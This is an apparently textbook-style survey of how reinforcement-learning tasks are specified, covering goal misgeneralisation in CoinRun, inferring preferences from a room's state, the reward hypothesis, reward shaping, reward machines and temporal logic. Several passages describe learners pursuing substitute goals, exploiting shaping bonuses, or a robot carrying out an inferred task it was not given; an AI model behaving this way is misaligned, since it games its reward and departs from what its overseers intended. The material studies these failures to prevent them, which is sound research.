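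In the training levels, getting the coin and going to the end always earned the same reward. The task was therefore underspecified, because behaviour the teacher didn't intend also satisfied it fully. The reward function's code did distinguish the two goals, but a learner never sees that code. It receives only the rewards for the states it visits, and none of its start states led to a state where the two goals would have earned different rewards.

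A player running to the end often hits the coin by accident, so the success rates in this experiment are hard to interpret. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, trained a standard learner on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. When the coin was placed randomly, the learner got it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that picked up coins only in passing got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may just reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

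To find out what the learner was pursuing instead, Langosco and colleagues also replaced the wall at the end of the level with one that the player could walk through. If the goal had been to reach the wall, the learner should have stopped there, but it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. So the learner had picked up two substitutes for the intended goal, "move right" in its actions and "be at the wall" in its estimates.

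Start states can mislead a learner through other features too. In one maze game, learners earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the learners went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

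### How much variety is enough?

A little variety in the start states can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the learners became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that learners trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level. But in another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the learners had to find cheese near the top right-hand corner of a maze. They kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region, so a teacher can't count on 2% being enough in other tasks.

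*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a learner may keep pursuing a substitute goal when few training levels distinguish it from the true one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels distinguishes the two goals. A learner that always pursues the substitute loses at most α in average return. Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so suppose it stops within ε of the best average return. If α is no bigger than ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the substitute everywhere.

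Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by the learner's regret, which is the gap between its return on a level and the best return possible there. An adversary looks for the levels with the highest regret, and the learner practises on those. If the learner ignores the coin, the adversary will find levels where the coin is somewhere else, even if those levels were originally rare. They proved that any policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best return on every mix of levels. In their gridworld experiments, practical versions of this method resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on a fixed mix did, but didn't always prevent it.

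The method still requires the teacher to provide a simulator capable of producing levels that distinguish the goals, and a reward that is correct in those levels. If the coin is at the end wall in every available level, the adversary cannot find one that distinguishes reaching the coin from reaching the wall.

The theorem about rare exceptions shows only that a learner could end up with the wrong goal. Whether it does depends on which features it picks up most easily. To study this, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 learners to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Twelve learners trained on one goal object, and the other 96 trained on one and then another. The researchers then gave each learner a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

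The learners' choices were surprisingly orderly. One score per object for each learner was enough to predict, in 89.73% of held-out pairs, which object that learner would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, so a learner's behaviour in new situations can depend on earlier tasks as well as the current one.

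Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite about colour and shape. Their learners trained on a yellow line and, when given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, chose the gem 89% of the time. Teachers therefore can't yet rely on a general rule about which feature a learner will pick up, so it's safer to vary every feature that shouldn't matter.

This ambiguity also arises outside mazes and platform games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves the general result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. In one of its examples, an engineer trains a program with labels that are always correct. The program may learn to give either the correct label or the label the engineer would give. Both behaviours are optimal in training, and they differ only on cases that would fool the engineer.

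### What a room reveals about the people in it

In the cases so far, a teacher or a level generator chose the start states. A household robot, however, starts in a room where people have been living, and the state of the room is evidence of what they want. If a vase is standing unbroken in the middle of the floor, people have probably been walking around it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. They assume that a person, Alice, acted in the environment for T steps before the robot arrived, and that she usually chose actions that were good by her own reward function. The algorithm considers the possible histories that could have led to the observed state s₀, and looks for the reward function under which that state was most likely:

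$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \ln \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

The parameters θ say how much Alice likes or dislikes each of a list of features, such as the number of broken vases.

Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, with a 50% chance of breaking the vase on each crossing if she doesn't care about it and a 5% chance if she does. The probability that the vase survives all ten crossings is about 0.1% if she doesn't care and about 60% if she does. An unbroken vase is therefore about 600 times more likely if she cares.

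In Shah and colleagues' version, Alice tells the robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase. The robot adds what it has inferred about Alice's preferences to the reward she specified, and walks around the vase. A simpler rule that penalises any change to the room also protects the vase, but if the room contains a toy train running on a track, the robot immediately breaks it, because a broken train stays in the same place. Shah and colleagues' algorithm gives no weight to the train's position, since a preference about it wouldn't help explain the state of the room.

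The algorithm can even infer a whole task. In one test the specified reward was zero everywhere, and the only clue was a basket holding two apples near some apple trees. The robot inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and began to harvest them. Shah and colleagues aren't sure this is desirable, because a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one it was given.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so its condition was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked through it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase because it considered histories in which she would have had to walk past the vase.

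Shah and colleagues call some of their assumptions unrealistic. The robot has to know how the environment works, and a person has to write the list of features by hand. The robot also needs a reasonable value for T. If T is too small, Alice has hardly done anything and her actions could have served many goals. If T is too large, the robot still learns what to avoid but can miss the tasks. For example, if Alice has picked only two apples in 100 steps, the robot will conclude that she doesn't want apples very much.

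Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues trained networks to simulate backwards from the observed state, and learned the features from data. A simulated robot could sometimes reproduce a skill, such as balancing on its front leg, from a single snapshot, although the method still needs a simulator. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) considers histories of every length instead of a fixed T. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the start state as one of many kinds of human choice that a robot can learn from, alongside explicit rewards and punishments. In its example, a robot that sees a spotless carpet beside a paved path can infer that it should keep off the carpet.

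All of these methods depend on people having shaped the state on purpose. No one placed the coin in a randomly generated CoinRun level, so its position is no evidence of what anyone wants. People also want some things they did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the air, and live with some things they don't want. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, Bob's room is a mess only because he is too busy to clean it.

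## What can a reward function say, and what can it not?

A teacher who writes a reward function states the task directly, as a number for every step the learner takes, rather than leaving the learner to guess what people want from the state of a room. Most reinforcement-learning researchers assume that such numbers are enough to specify a task. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step.

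### What a goal has to be like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals fit. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Because most tasks involve chance, the preferences also cover lotteries, such as a 50% chance of one history and a 50% chance of another. They proved that a Markov reward function, which depends only on the latest step, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

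- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the teacher prefers one of them or is indifferent. Having no view isn't allowed.
- Transitivity: a teacher who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if someone likes apples best, bananas next and chocolate least, some lottery between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.
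- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount γ that depends only on that step.

The first four are the classic axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. They guarantee that every history has a utility u, and that the teacher ranks lotteries by their expected utility. A teacher could then reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far, but this amount might depend on everything that has happened since the start. Temporal γ-indifference removes that dependence. Write t·A for the history A with the step t put in front of it. The axiom then requires

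$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,]$$

Now let B be the empty history, which has a utility of 0:

$$u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

The utility of a single step, u(t), is its reward, and applying the equation repeatedly gives the discounted return. The discount can vary from step to step, as in White's scheme.

Ordinary goals can violate an axiom. For example, a teacher might want a robot to deliver as many parcels as possible while breaking no more than one a day on average.

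| Plan | Deliveries per day | Breakages per day |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 |
| Fast | 20 | 2 |
| Careful, but a coin toss decides each morning whether to work | 5 | 0 |
| Fast, but a coin toss decides each morning whether to work | 10 | 1 |

The teacher prefers the careful plan to the fast one, which breaks too many parcels. But if a coin toss decides whether the robot works at all, the fast plan keeps average breakages within the limit and delivers twice as much as the careful plan, so the teacher prefers the fast one. This reversal violates independence, so no reward function can rank the plans as this teacher does. Bowling and colleagues give a similar abstract example and show that limits on averages can also violate continuity.

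Giving safety strict priority violates only the continuity axiom. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider an accident so bad that the teacher rejects any chance of it, whatever the benefit. Then no lottery between the accident and an excellent outcome is exactly as good as a mediocre but safe outcome. They prove that representing this preference takes two numbers, compared in order. The learner first maximises the probability of safety and uses expected return only to break ties.

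Much of the usual theory still holds after this change, including that one deterministic policy is best from every start state. With a limit on averages, by contrast, the best policy may have to act at random, and it may depend on where episodes begin. But under a strict priority, the delivery robot would never leave the dock if leaving added even a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such objectives suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, and that these may be uncommon. They add that an ordinary reward may be enough for a specific task when the environment is known and fixed.

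### Three definitions of a task

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over what happens. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier started from behaviour. In their setup, Alice has a task in mind and has to convey it through rewards to Bob, a learner that maximises them. They consider three things that Alice might mean by a task:

- A set of acceptable policies. In a gridworld, "always move in the same direction" allows four policies, one for each direction.
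- An ordering of policies. Alice may consider some policies great, some good and some terrible, and have no opinion on the rest. This lets her state that walking into a fire is worse than never leaving the start, which "reach the goal quickly" doesn't convey.
- An ordering of trajectories, which are runs of a fixed number of steps. Alice can then say that safely reaching the goal within thirty steps is good, and so is reaching a halfway point within twenty.

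A reward function expresses the task if the returns from the start state meet Alice's requirements. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, for example, those policies must all have the highest possible return, and every other policy must have a lower one. Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three definitions allows tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

An example with two states shows why. Suppose a robot rides a shuttle that goes back and forth between two stops, whatever the robot does. At each stop the robot raises a red or a green flag, and Alice wants it to use the same colour at both. Always red and always green are acceptable policies, but the two that mix colours aren't.

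Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for raising a flag at each stop. If the robot starts at the first stop and raises colour x there and colour y at the other, its return is

$$V(x, y) = \frac{r_1(x) + \gamma\, r_2(y)}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

The actions don't affect where the robot goes, so each stop contributes separately to the return. It follows that

$$V(\text{red}, \text{red}) + V(\text{green}, \text{green}) = V(\text{red}, \text{green}) + V(\text{green}, \text{red})$$

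because each side contains the same four rewards with the same weights. Now suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, with return V*. The returns of the two mixed policies must then add up to 2V*. Neither can be higher than V*, so both equal V*, and the mixed policies are optimal too. Alice would fail even if she only asked for both acceptable policies to beat both mixed ones, because the left side would then be larger than the right.

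Abel and colleagues use the opposite case, in which the learner must take different actions in the two states. Bowling and colleagues point out that such a task violates temporal γ-indifference, because the better action in one state depends on what the learner did in the other. Alice can solve the problem by adding the colour of the last flag to the state and rewarding a match.

### Finding a reward function, if there is one

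Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that determine whether a reward function can express a given task and, if so, find one. The algorithms rely on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend on the discounted time the policy spends in each state. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm works as follows:

1. List the acceptable policies, along with every policy that differs from one of them in a single action.
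2. Calculate how much discounted time each of these policies spends in each state.
3. Use linear programming to find rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return, and that make this return exceed the others by as large a margin as possible.

If the largest possible margin is zero, no reward function will work. The method runs in polynomial time if Alice lets the rewards take any value. If she must choose them from a finite set, a version of the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method for it is known. Alice also has to know which environment Bob will work in, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward function expresses it in both.

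To see how common inexpressible tasks are, the researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also designed a reward for a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the learner sometimes slips sideways. Alice accepted only two very cautious policies, both of which choose a safe action next to the fire and rely on slipping to make progress. Q-learning quickly found one of them with the designed reward, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. This way of teaching is demanding because Alice had to know which policies were acceptable before she could design the reward, and if she already knew that, she would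 have little need for a learner.

### Getting the best policy right and the others wrong

If Alice wants one particular deterministic policy, she can always make it optimal with a reward function that gives 1 whenever Bob takes the action that policy would take and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, acknowledge this but consider it too weak a test. In a complex environment the learner will probably never find the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies it might find instead.

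By this standard they show that reward functions fail on most tasks of three kinds.

- Several objectives: a single reward function can only express a weighted sum of them. A teacher who wants a robot to do as well as possible on whichever of cleaning and security is going worse can't state this with any choice of weights.
- Aversion to risk: a teacher may prefer a sure return of 5 to a coin toss between 11 and 0, which averages 5.5. Economists model this by applying a curved utility function to the total, but Skalse and Abate prove that no step-by-step reward can reproduce the effect.
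- Keeping options open: an instruction like "always be able to return to the start" concerns what the learner could have done as well as what it did.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a fixed discount can also make a reward function rank plans wrongly. In his example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths, and can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns a utility of 100 to the low path, 0 to the middle path and 50 to the high path, and also assigns utilities to several routes that include jumps. With γ = 0.9, a reward function that fits the utilities of the best plans gives −30 for staying on the high path and −20 for staying on the middle one, which reverses their order. Pitis proves that no other fixed discount below 1 fixes this.

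Pitis therefore lets the discount depend on the state and the action. He derives this from seven axioms, including versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Unlike White's discount, his can exceed 1, as long as later rewards eventually count for less and less. The teacher then has to specify the discount function correctly as well as the reward function. Even a small error can matter, because raising a constant discount from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a steady stream of rewards by about 11%.

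A fixed discount can still get the best policy right. Let U*(s, a) be the utility of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and U*(s′) the utility of acting as well as possible from the next state. Pitis shows that the reward

$$R(s, a) = U^*(s, a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\,U^*(s')\,]$$

makes the best policy optimal for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1. But the teacher would have to know the utility of acting perfectly in order to write this reward, and it could still misrank policies that fall short of the best.

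### Other ways to state an objective

Reward functions are one of many ways to state an objective. Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 of them, in all 289 ordered pairs, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The comparison covers policies that choose actions based only on the current state. Six of the 17 are practical alternatives with quite different strengths.

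| Objective | How it scores a policy | A consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted return | A tiny change in the policy changes the score only slightly |
| Reward machine | The same, but rewards also depend on progress so far | The same |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Anything that happens only early on doesn't count |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a logical statement about the whole run is true | It can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
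| Function of the expected return | Any function the teacher chooses | The teacher can ask for "at least 0.5" and be indifferent to anything higher |
| Regularised reward | Expected return plus a term for the action probabilities | The teacher can favour a policy for being random |

Each of the last five can express a ranking that none of the other four can. The gradual scores of Markov reward can be a problem. Suppose a robot next to its dock moves in with probability p at each step and otherwise waits. If the task is only to dock eventually, every p above 0 is perfect and p = 0 is a complete failure. Temporal logic can express this, but a discounted return can't, because a p very close to 0 has to score almost the same as p = 0.

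A teacher can express the most by ranking all policies directly. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no method could optimise such a ranking in general, so a teacher has to balance what an objective can express against how well a learner can pursue it. They leave that trade-off to future work.

### Rewarding an outcome and rewarding a hint

In practice, teachers use rewards to encourage agents as well as to rank policies. An outcome reward is given for something the teacher wants, such as a robot reaching its dock. A hint is a reward for a sign of progress, such as getting closer to the dock, that the teacher wouldn't value if it never led there. An agent can come to pursue a hint as a goal in its own right, as the bonus for entering the cell beside the dock showed.

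A bonus for every move that brings the robot closer has the same flaw, because the robot can keep collecting it by stepping back and forth. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a marathon runner whose goal is to beat the previous day's time. The best way to keep meeting that goal is to slow down again after each faster day, unless the runner also counts a slower day as a loss.

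Ng, Harada and Russell's potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, includes that loss. For an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials in between cancel, and the starting term is the same for every policy. If the episode never ends, the last term shrinks to zero. If Φ is minus the number of moves to the dock, the robot that steps back and forth next to the dock forever gets a total of 1 from shaping, and a robot that docks at once gets the same 1 plus its reward for docking.

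In an episode that does end, the last term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), depends on where and when it ends, and this can change the best policy. Suppose the teacher knows the dock is on the east side and sets Φ to twice the number of columns the robot is east of its start. The dock and the open stairwell are both three columns east of the start, so both have a potential of 6. The robot can fall down the stairwell after three moves, for a shaped return of 0.9³ × 6, about 4.4. Docking takes six moves and has a shaped return of 0.59 + 0.9⁶ × 6, about 3.8, so the robot does better by falling.

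Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero solves this, because the last term then disappears. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that shaping then preserves the ranking of all policies by return, not just the best policy. Such shaping therefore passes Skalse and Abate's stricter test. If a program learns the potential from data, Bahrpeyma warns that the designer has to set the terminal values to zero explicitly, because training won't necessarily do so.

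Individual hints can still mislead. Let Φ again be minus the number of moves to the dock, with 0 at the dock and the stairwell. In the cell just north of the stairwell, the robot is two moves from the dock. A step towards the dock earns a hint of 1.1, while a step into the stairwell earns 2. Over the whole episode, docking earns 2.9 and the stairwell earns 2, but until the learner has found the dock, the hints favour the stairwell. *Reward Machines* (2020) reports the same effect with a simulated robot that fetches coffee and gets a positive hint for breaking a decoration. The teacher can't fix this by giving bad endings a lower potential, because the guarantee requires all terminal states to have the same potential.

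The potential doesn't have to be accurate, so it is a good way to give the agent advice that may be wrong. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) builds the potential using a model that interprets images and text, and keeps improving the potential during training. According to the paper, the best policy stays the same even when the potential is wrong or changes over time. However, most successful robotics work has used simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*. In those systems, the bonuses are part of the task, whether or not the designers intended them to be.

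### Is one number enough?

In 2021, Silver and colleagues argued that maximising a single reward is enough to drive most intelligent behaviour in nature and machines. Vamplew and colleagues replied that building and aligning general AI requires several separate rewards, as Subramani and colleagues recount. The expressivity results bear mainly on Sutton's hypothesis about which goals a reward can represent, and less on Silver and colleagues' claim about what maximising a reward can produce.

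Subramani and colleagues ask whether a goal that violates the axioms could still be reasonable. Completeness has drawn the most philosophical criticism. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that a reward function forces a comparison between things that may have no common measure, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. They would still use rewards, but they want researchers to recognize the limits of rewards and try other ways of describing goals.

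Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, extend the criticism to biology, arguing that evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers and that there is no fact about which is better. This objection is stronger against reward as a theory of life than against reward as a tool for teachers. A robot has to do something when happiness and justice conflict, so a teacher who doesn't compare them leaves the choice to chance or to the designer of the learning algorithm.

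Hamidi and Deacon's other argument matters more for teaching. An animal has to keep its body temperature within survivable limits rather than maximise it. They concede that a fixed formula can combine many such drives into one reward, but argue that no single reward can represent a goal like gathering food while keeping average risk below a limit. The best policy for that goal might be to forage with probability one half, whereas an ordinary reward function always has at least one optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

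The delivery robot's limit on breakages has the same form, and setting such a limit is not irrational, so independence is too strict a test of whether a goal makes sense. But a limit often stands in for a cost. If the teacher minds broken parcels because customers want refunds, a penalty equal to the refund expresses that concern, and no separate constraint is needed. The case for a separate constraint is strongest when the teacher cares about the limit itself, as with a legal cap on average emissions.

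Abel and Ho suggest treating reward as a language. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, just as a single word doesn't make a statement. Rewards get their meaning from the ranking of policies they produce, and very different reward functions can produce the same ranking. Languages for goals differ in which rankings they can express and in how easy they are to compute with. Markov reward can express only some rankings, but it is very convenient to compute with because it works with dynamic programming, a standard way to calculate the value of each state from the values of the states that follow it. Even two goals with nearly the same meaning can differ in usefulness. In Abel and Ho's example, eating out less and cooking at home more come to much the same thing, but the second is easier to plan for because a person can start by thinking of one dish to cook.

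## How can a teacher specify tasks that depend on order or history?

Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. A robot that arrives without coffee would still earn a reward for entering the office. Adding a reward for reaching the coffee station doesn't help, because the robot could collect it over and over, as it could with the bonus for the cell beside the dock. A Markov reward based on location alone therefore can't express the task. The learner needs a memory of its progress, and the teacher needs a convenient way to define that memory.

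### A reward machine for the coffee task

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task and gives rewards based on that progress. In their example, a robot on an office grid must deliver coffee without breaking any decorations by stepping on them.

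The teacher lists the events that matter, here coffee, office and decoration. After every move, a labelling function returns the events that have just occurred. The version of the machine in *Reward Machines* needs only two ordinary states and an end state for this task.

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet | Decoration | End | 0 |
| u₀ | Coffee | u₁ | 0 |
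| u₀ | Anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁: has coffee | Decoration | End | 0 |
| u₁ | Office | End | 1 |
| u₁ | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |

Suppose the robot enters the office first. The machine is in u₀, where the office counts as "anything else", so it stays in u₀ and the reward is 0. When the robot reaches a coffee station, the machine moves to u₁. Entering the office again now earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. If the robot had stepped on a decoration on the way, the episode would have ended with a reward of 0.

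In general, when an action a takes the robot from s to s′ while the machine is in state u, the labelling function L determines the machine's next state and the reward:

$$u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')), \qquad r = \delta_r(u, L(s,a,s'))$$

The pair (s, u) captures all the history that the reward depends on, which s alone does not. So the learner bases its actions on the pair and can use any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. This makes the set of states larger. An office with 100 cells becomes a problem with 200 pairs, plus the terminal state.

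A machine with a single state is an ordinary Markov reward function. With more states, a teacher can specify sequences, loops and subtasks that the learner may do in any order. For example, a machine with four ordinary states can reward delivering both coffee and mail, whichever the robot picks up first.

### What the learner gains from seeing the machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that there is little reason to hide the reward function's code from the learner, since someone had to write it anyway.

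A learner that is given the reward machine can reuse its experience. The robot's first visit to the office earned nothing, and from that an ordinary learner would learn only that going to the office is a poor way to get coffee. But the floor plan is the same with or without coffee, so a learner with the machine can calculate that the same move would have earned 1 in u₁. It therefore starts learning the way to the office before it has ever found the coffee. A method called CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines) makes this calculation for every machine state after every action. It also works across tasks, so a robot that passes the office while on patrol gets better at deliveries.

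A second method, HRM (hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines), splits the task up by learning a separate policy for each move between machine states and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. Each lower-level policy is trained to finish its own step as fast as possible, which can make the whole task less efficient. For instance, the robot will go to the nearest coffee station even if another one is on a shorter overall route to the office.

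Finally, potential-based shaping can be computed from the machine itself. The method treats the machine as a small decision process in which the learner can make any event happen, calculates the value of each state, and uses the negative of that value as the potential. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the robot receives an extra 0.09 for each step without an event before it has coffee, and an extra 0.1 for each such step afterwards.

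*Reward Machines* compares these methods with ordinary learning on the same pairs of states. In 60 runs on the office grid, where the agent practised four tasks in turn, CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally. HRM improved faster at first but settled on worse policies. Both methods outperformed ordinary learning by much more in a Minecraft-like world with ten crafting tasks, where rewards were rarer.

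In one experiment, a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, minus a small penalty for using force. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. Averaged over 20 runs, the robot eventually completed about nine laps per episode with CRM and about six with HRM. With HRM, it ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, while with CRM it learned to slow down before turning. DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, did no better than random after 30 million steps.

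HRM did better on a second task, in which the robot had to run past four markers to a distant point. It got there in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took 120 steps in some of its successful runs. Only the last point brought a large reward, so rewards stayed rare even when CRM imagined the machine in a different state. HRM gave its separate policies a bonus at every marker. Automatic shaping helped CRM and ordinary Q-learning on the grids but not in the continuous environments.

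### Tasks that need counting

A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't count without limit. Suppose a robot must press a button as many times as a light has flashed. A teacher can build a machine that handles up to a hundred flashes, but no single machine handles every number.

Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, replaced the machine with a monitor that can store and compare numbers. They tested it on a grid of letters. The learner visited A and was shown a number N from 1 to 10, then had to visit B, then C, and then D exactly N times. It learned the task for every N. Learners using an earlier kind of machine with counters succeeded only up to N = 3, the highest value the researchers had designed those machines to handle. The result therefore reflects how much a teacher has to write in advance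 more than how well the learners learn. In another task, the right final letter depended on whether a count had reached a threshold M. The older specifications grew in proportion to M, while the new one stayed the same size.

Donnelly and colleagues also hid the monitor's state from the learner, with N fixed at 1. That learner never mastered the task reliably, whereas one that was given the state did, even without intermediate rewards. However, a monitor that can store any number may have infinitely many states, and the usual guarantee that Q-learning will find the best policy then no longer applies.

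### Writing the task in logic

Drawing a machine by hand is tedious for long tasks, so a teacher can instead write a formula and have software build the machine from it. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds statements about time to "and", "or" and "not". "Eventually g" means that g is true at some point, and "always g" means that g is true at every step. "g until h" means that h becomes true at some point and g is true at every step before that. The learner tries to maximise the probability that its run satisfies the formula. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) showed that many standard tasks follow a few patterns.

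| Formula | Standard task |
|---|---|
| Eventually goal | Drive a car to the top of a hill |
| Always not fallen | Balance a pole on a cart |
| Eventually (pick-up and eventually drop-off) | Deliver a taxi passenger |
| Eventually always upright | Swing up a pendulum and keep it there |
| Not hazard until goal | Cross a grid safely |

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2019), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, reduced the logic to four constructions. `achieve` names a condition to reach, `ensuring` names one to maintain throughout, a semicolon puts two tasks in order, and `or` offers a choice. The coffee task fits on one line:

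`(achieve coffee; achieve office) ensuring no_decoration`

Their tool, SPECTRL, turns such a line into a "task monitor", which is like a reward machine with registers for storing numbers. In their main example, a robot must reach point q and then point p without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel. Four registers record how close it came to q, how close it came to p, its smallest distance from the obstacle and its lowest fuel level. The scales are set so that each number is positive only if the robot succeeded at that part of the task. The final reward is the smallest of the four, so doing well on one part can't make up for failing another.

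A run that doesn't complete every stage earns partial credit for the stages it completed and for getting close to the next one. This credit never reverses the order of two runs with different final rewards, so in a deterministic environment the best policy stays the best. If chance is involved, the learner maximises an average over many runs, and the averages may still be in the wrong order even when single runs are ranked correctly.

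SPECTRL nevertheless worked well in a simulation with random movement errors. It reached at least 97% success on each of seven navigation tasks, the longest with five waypoints. In one task, the robot started at (5, 0) and had to visit (5, 10), return to (5, 0) and then go to (10, 0). The right move at (5, 0) depended on whether the robot had already visited (5, 10). Two competing methods did not keep track of past visits, and they did poorly on this task and the two longer ones.

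### When the same rewards mean something else

Littman and colleagues also used logic because, as they show, the same rewards can call for different behaviour when the environment changes. They compare a reward function to a program, which should do the same job whatever its input.

In their example, reaching the goal earns 1, each step in a bad state costs r, and γ is 0.8. A careless route crosses one bad state and then reaches the goal. A careful route avoids that state, but with probability p the robot slips into another bad state and stays there forever. The teacher wants the best chance of reaching the goal without touching a bad state. The careless route never achieves this and the careful one does with probability 1 − p, so the careful route is better whenever p is below 1. The returns are:

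$$\text{careless: } 0.8 - r \qquad\qquad \text{careful: } 0.8(1-p) - 5pr$$

The careful route has the higher return if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. The 5 appears because a penalty of r at every step forever has a discounted total of r/(1 − 0.8), or 5r. When p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. When p is 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works, and a harsher one increases the careless route's advantage. A teacher who tuned the penalty on a dry floor would therefore get careless behaviour on a wet one.

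The careful route scores higher under the formula "not bad until goal" in both cases, because the software adds a memory of whether the robot has touched a bad state, and contacts after the first make no difference. But the example is weaker evidence against rewards in general, because a teacher could also end the episode at the first bad state and give a reward of 1 for the goal. The careless route would then get 0 and the careful one 0.8(1 − p), so the careful route would score higher for every p below 1.

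### The price of "always" and "eventually"

Littman and colleagues also show that ordinary temporal logic has a serious drawback for learning. Suppose a robot's task is to stay in a room forever, and it must choose between two actions. One keeps it in the room with probability p₁ at each step, and the other with probability p₂. If p₁ is exactly 1, the first action always succeeds. If p₁ is 0.999999, the robot will eventually leave, so the probability of success is 0. No fixed number of trials is enough to distinguish 1 from probabilities arbitrarily close to it, so no learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a bounded amount of practice. "Eventually leave the room" has the same problem, since it is true exactly when "always stay" is false. Discounted rewards avoid the problem because a small error in an estimated probability causes only a small error in the return.

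Their remedy is geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), in which each temporal operator has a small probability θ of expiring at every step. "Always stay in the room" then means staying until the operator expires. If the robot stays with probability p at each step, it succeeds with probability

$$\frac{\theta}{1-(1-\theta)p}$$

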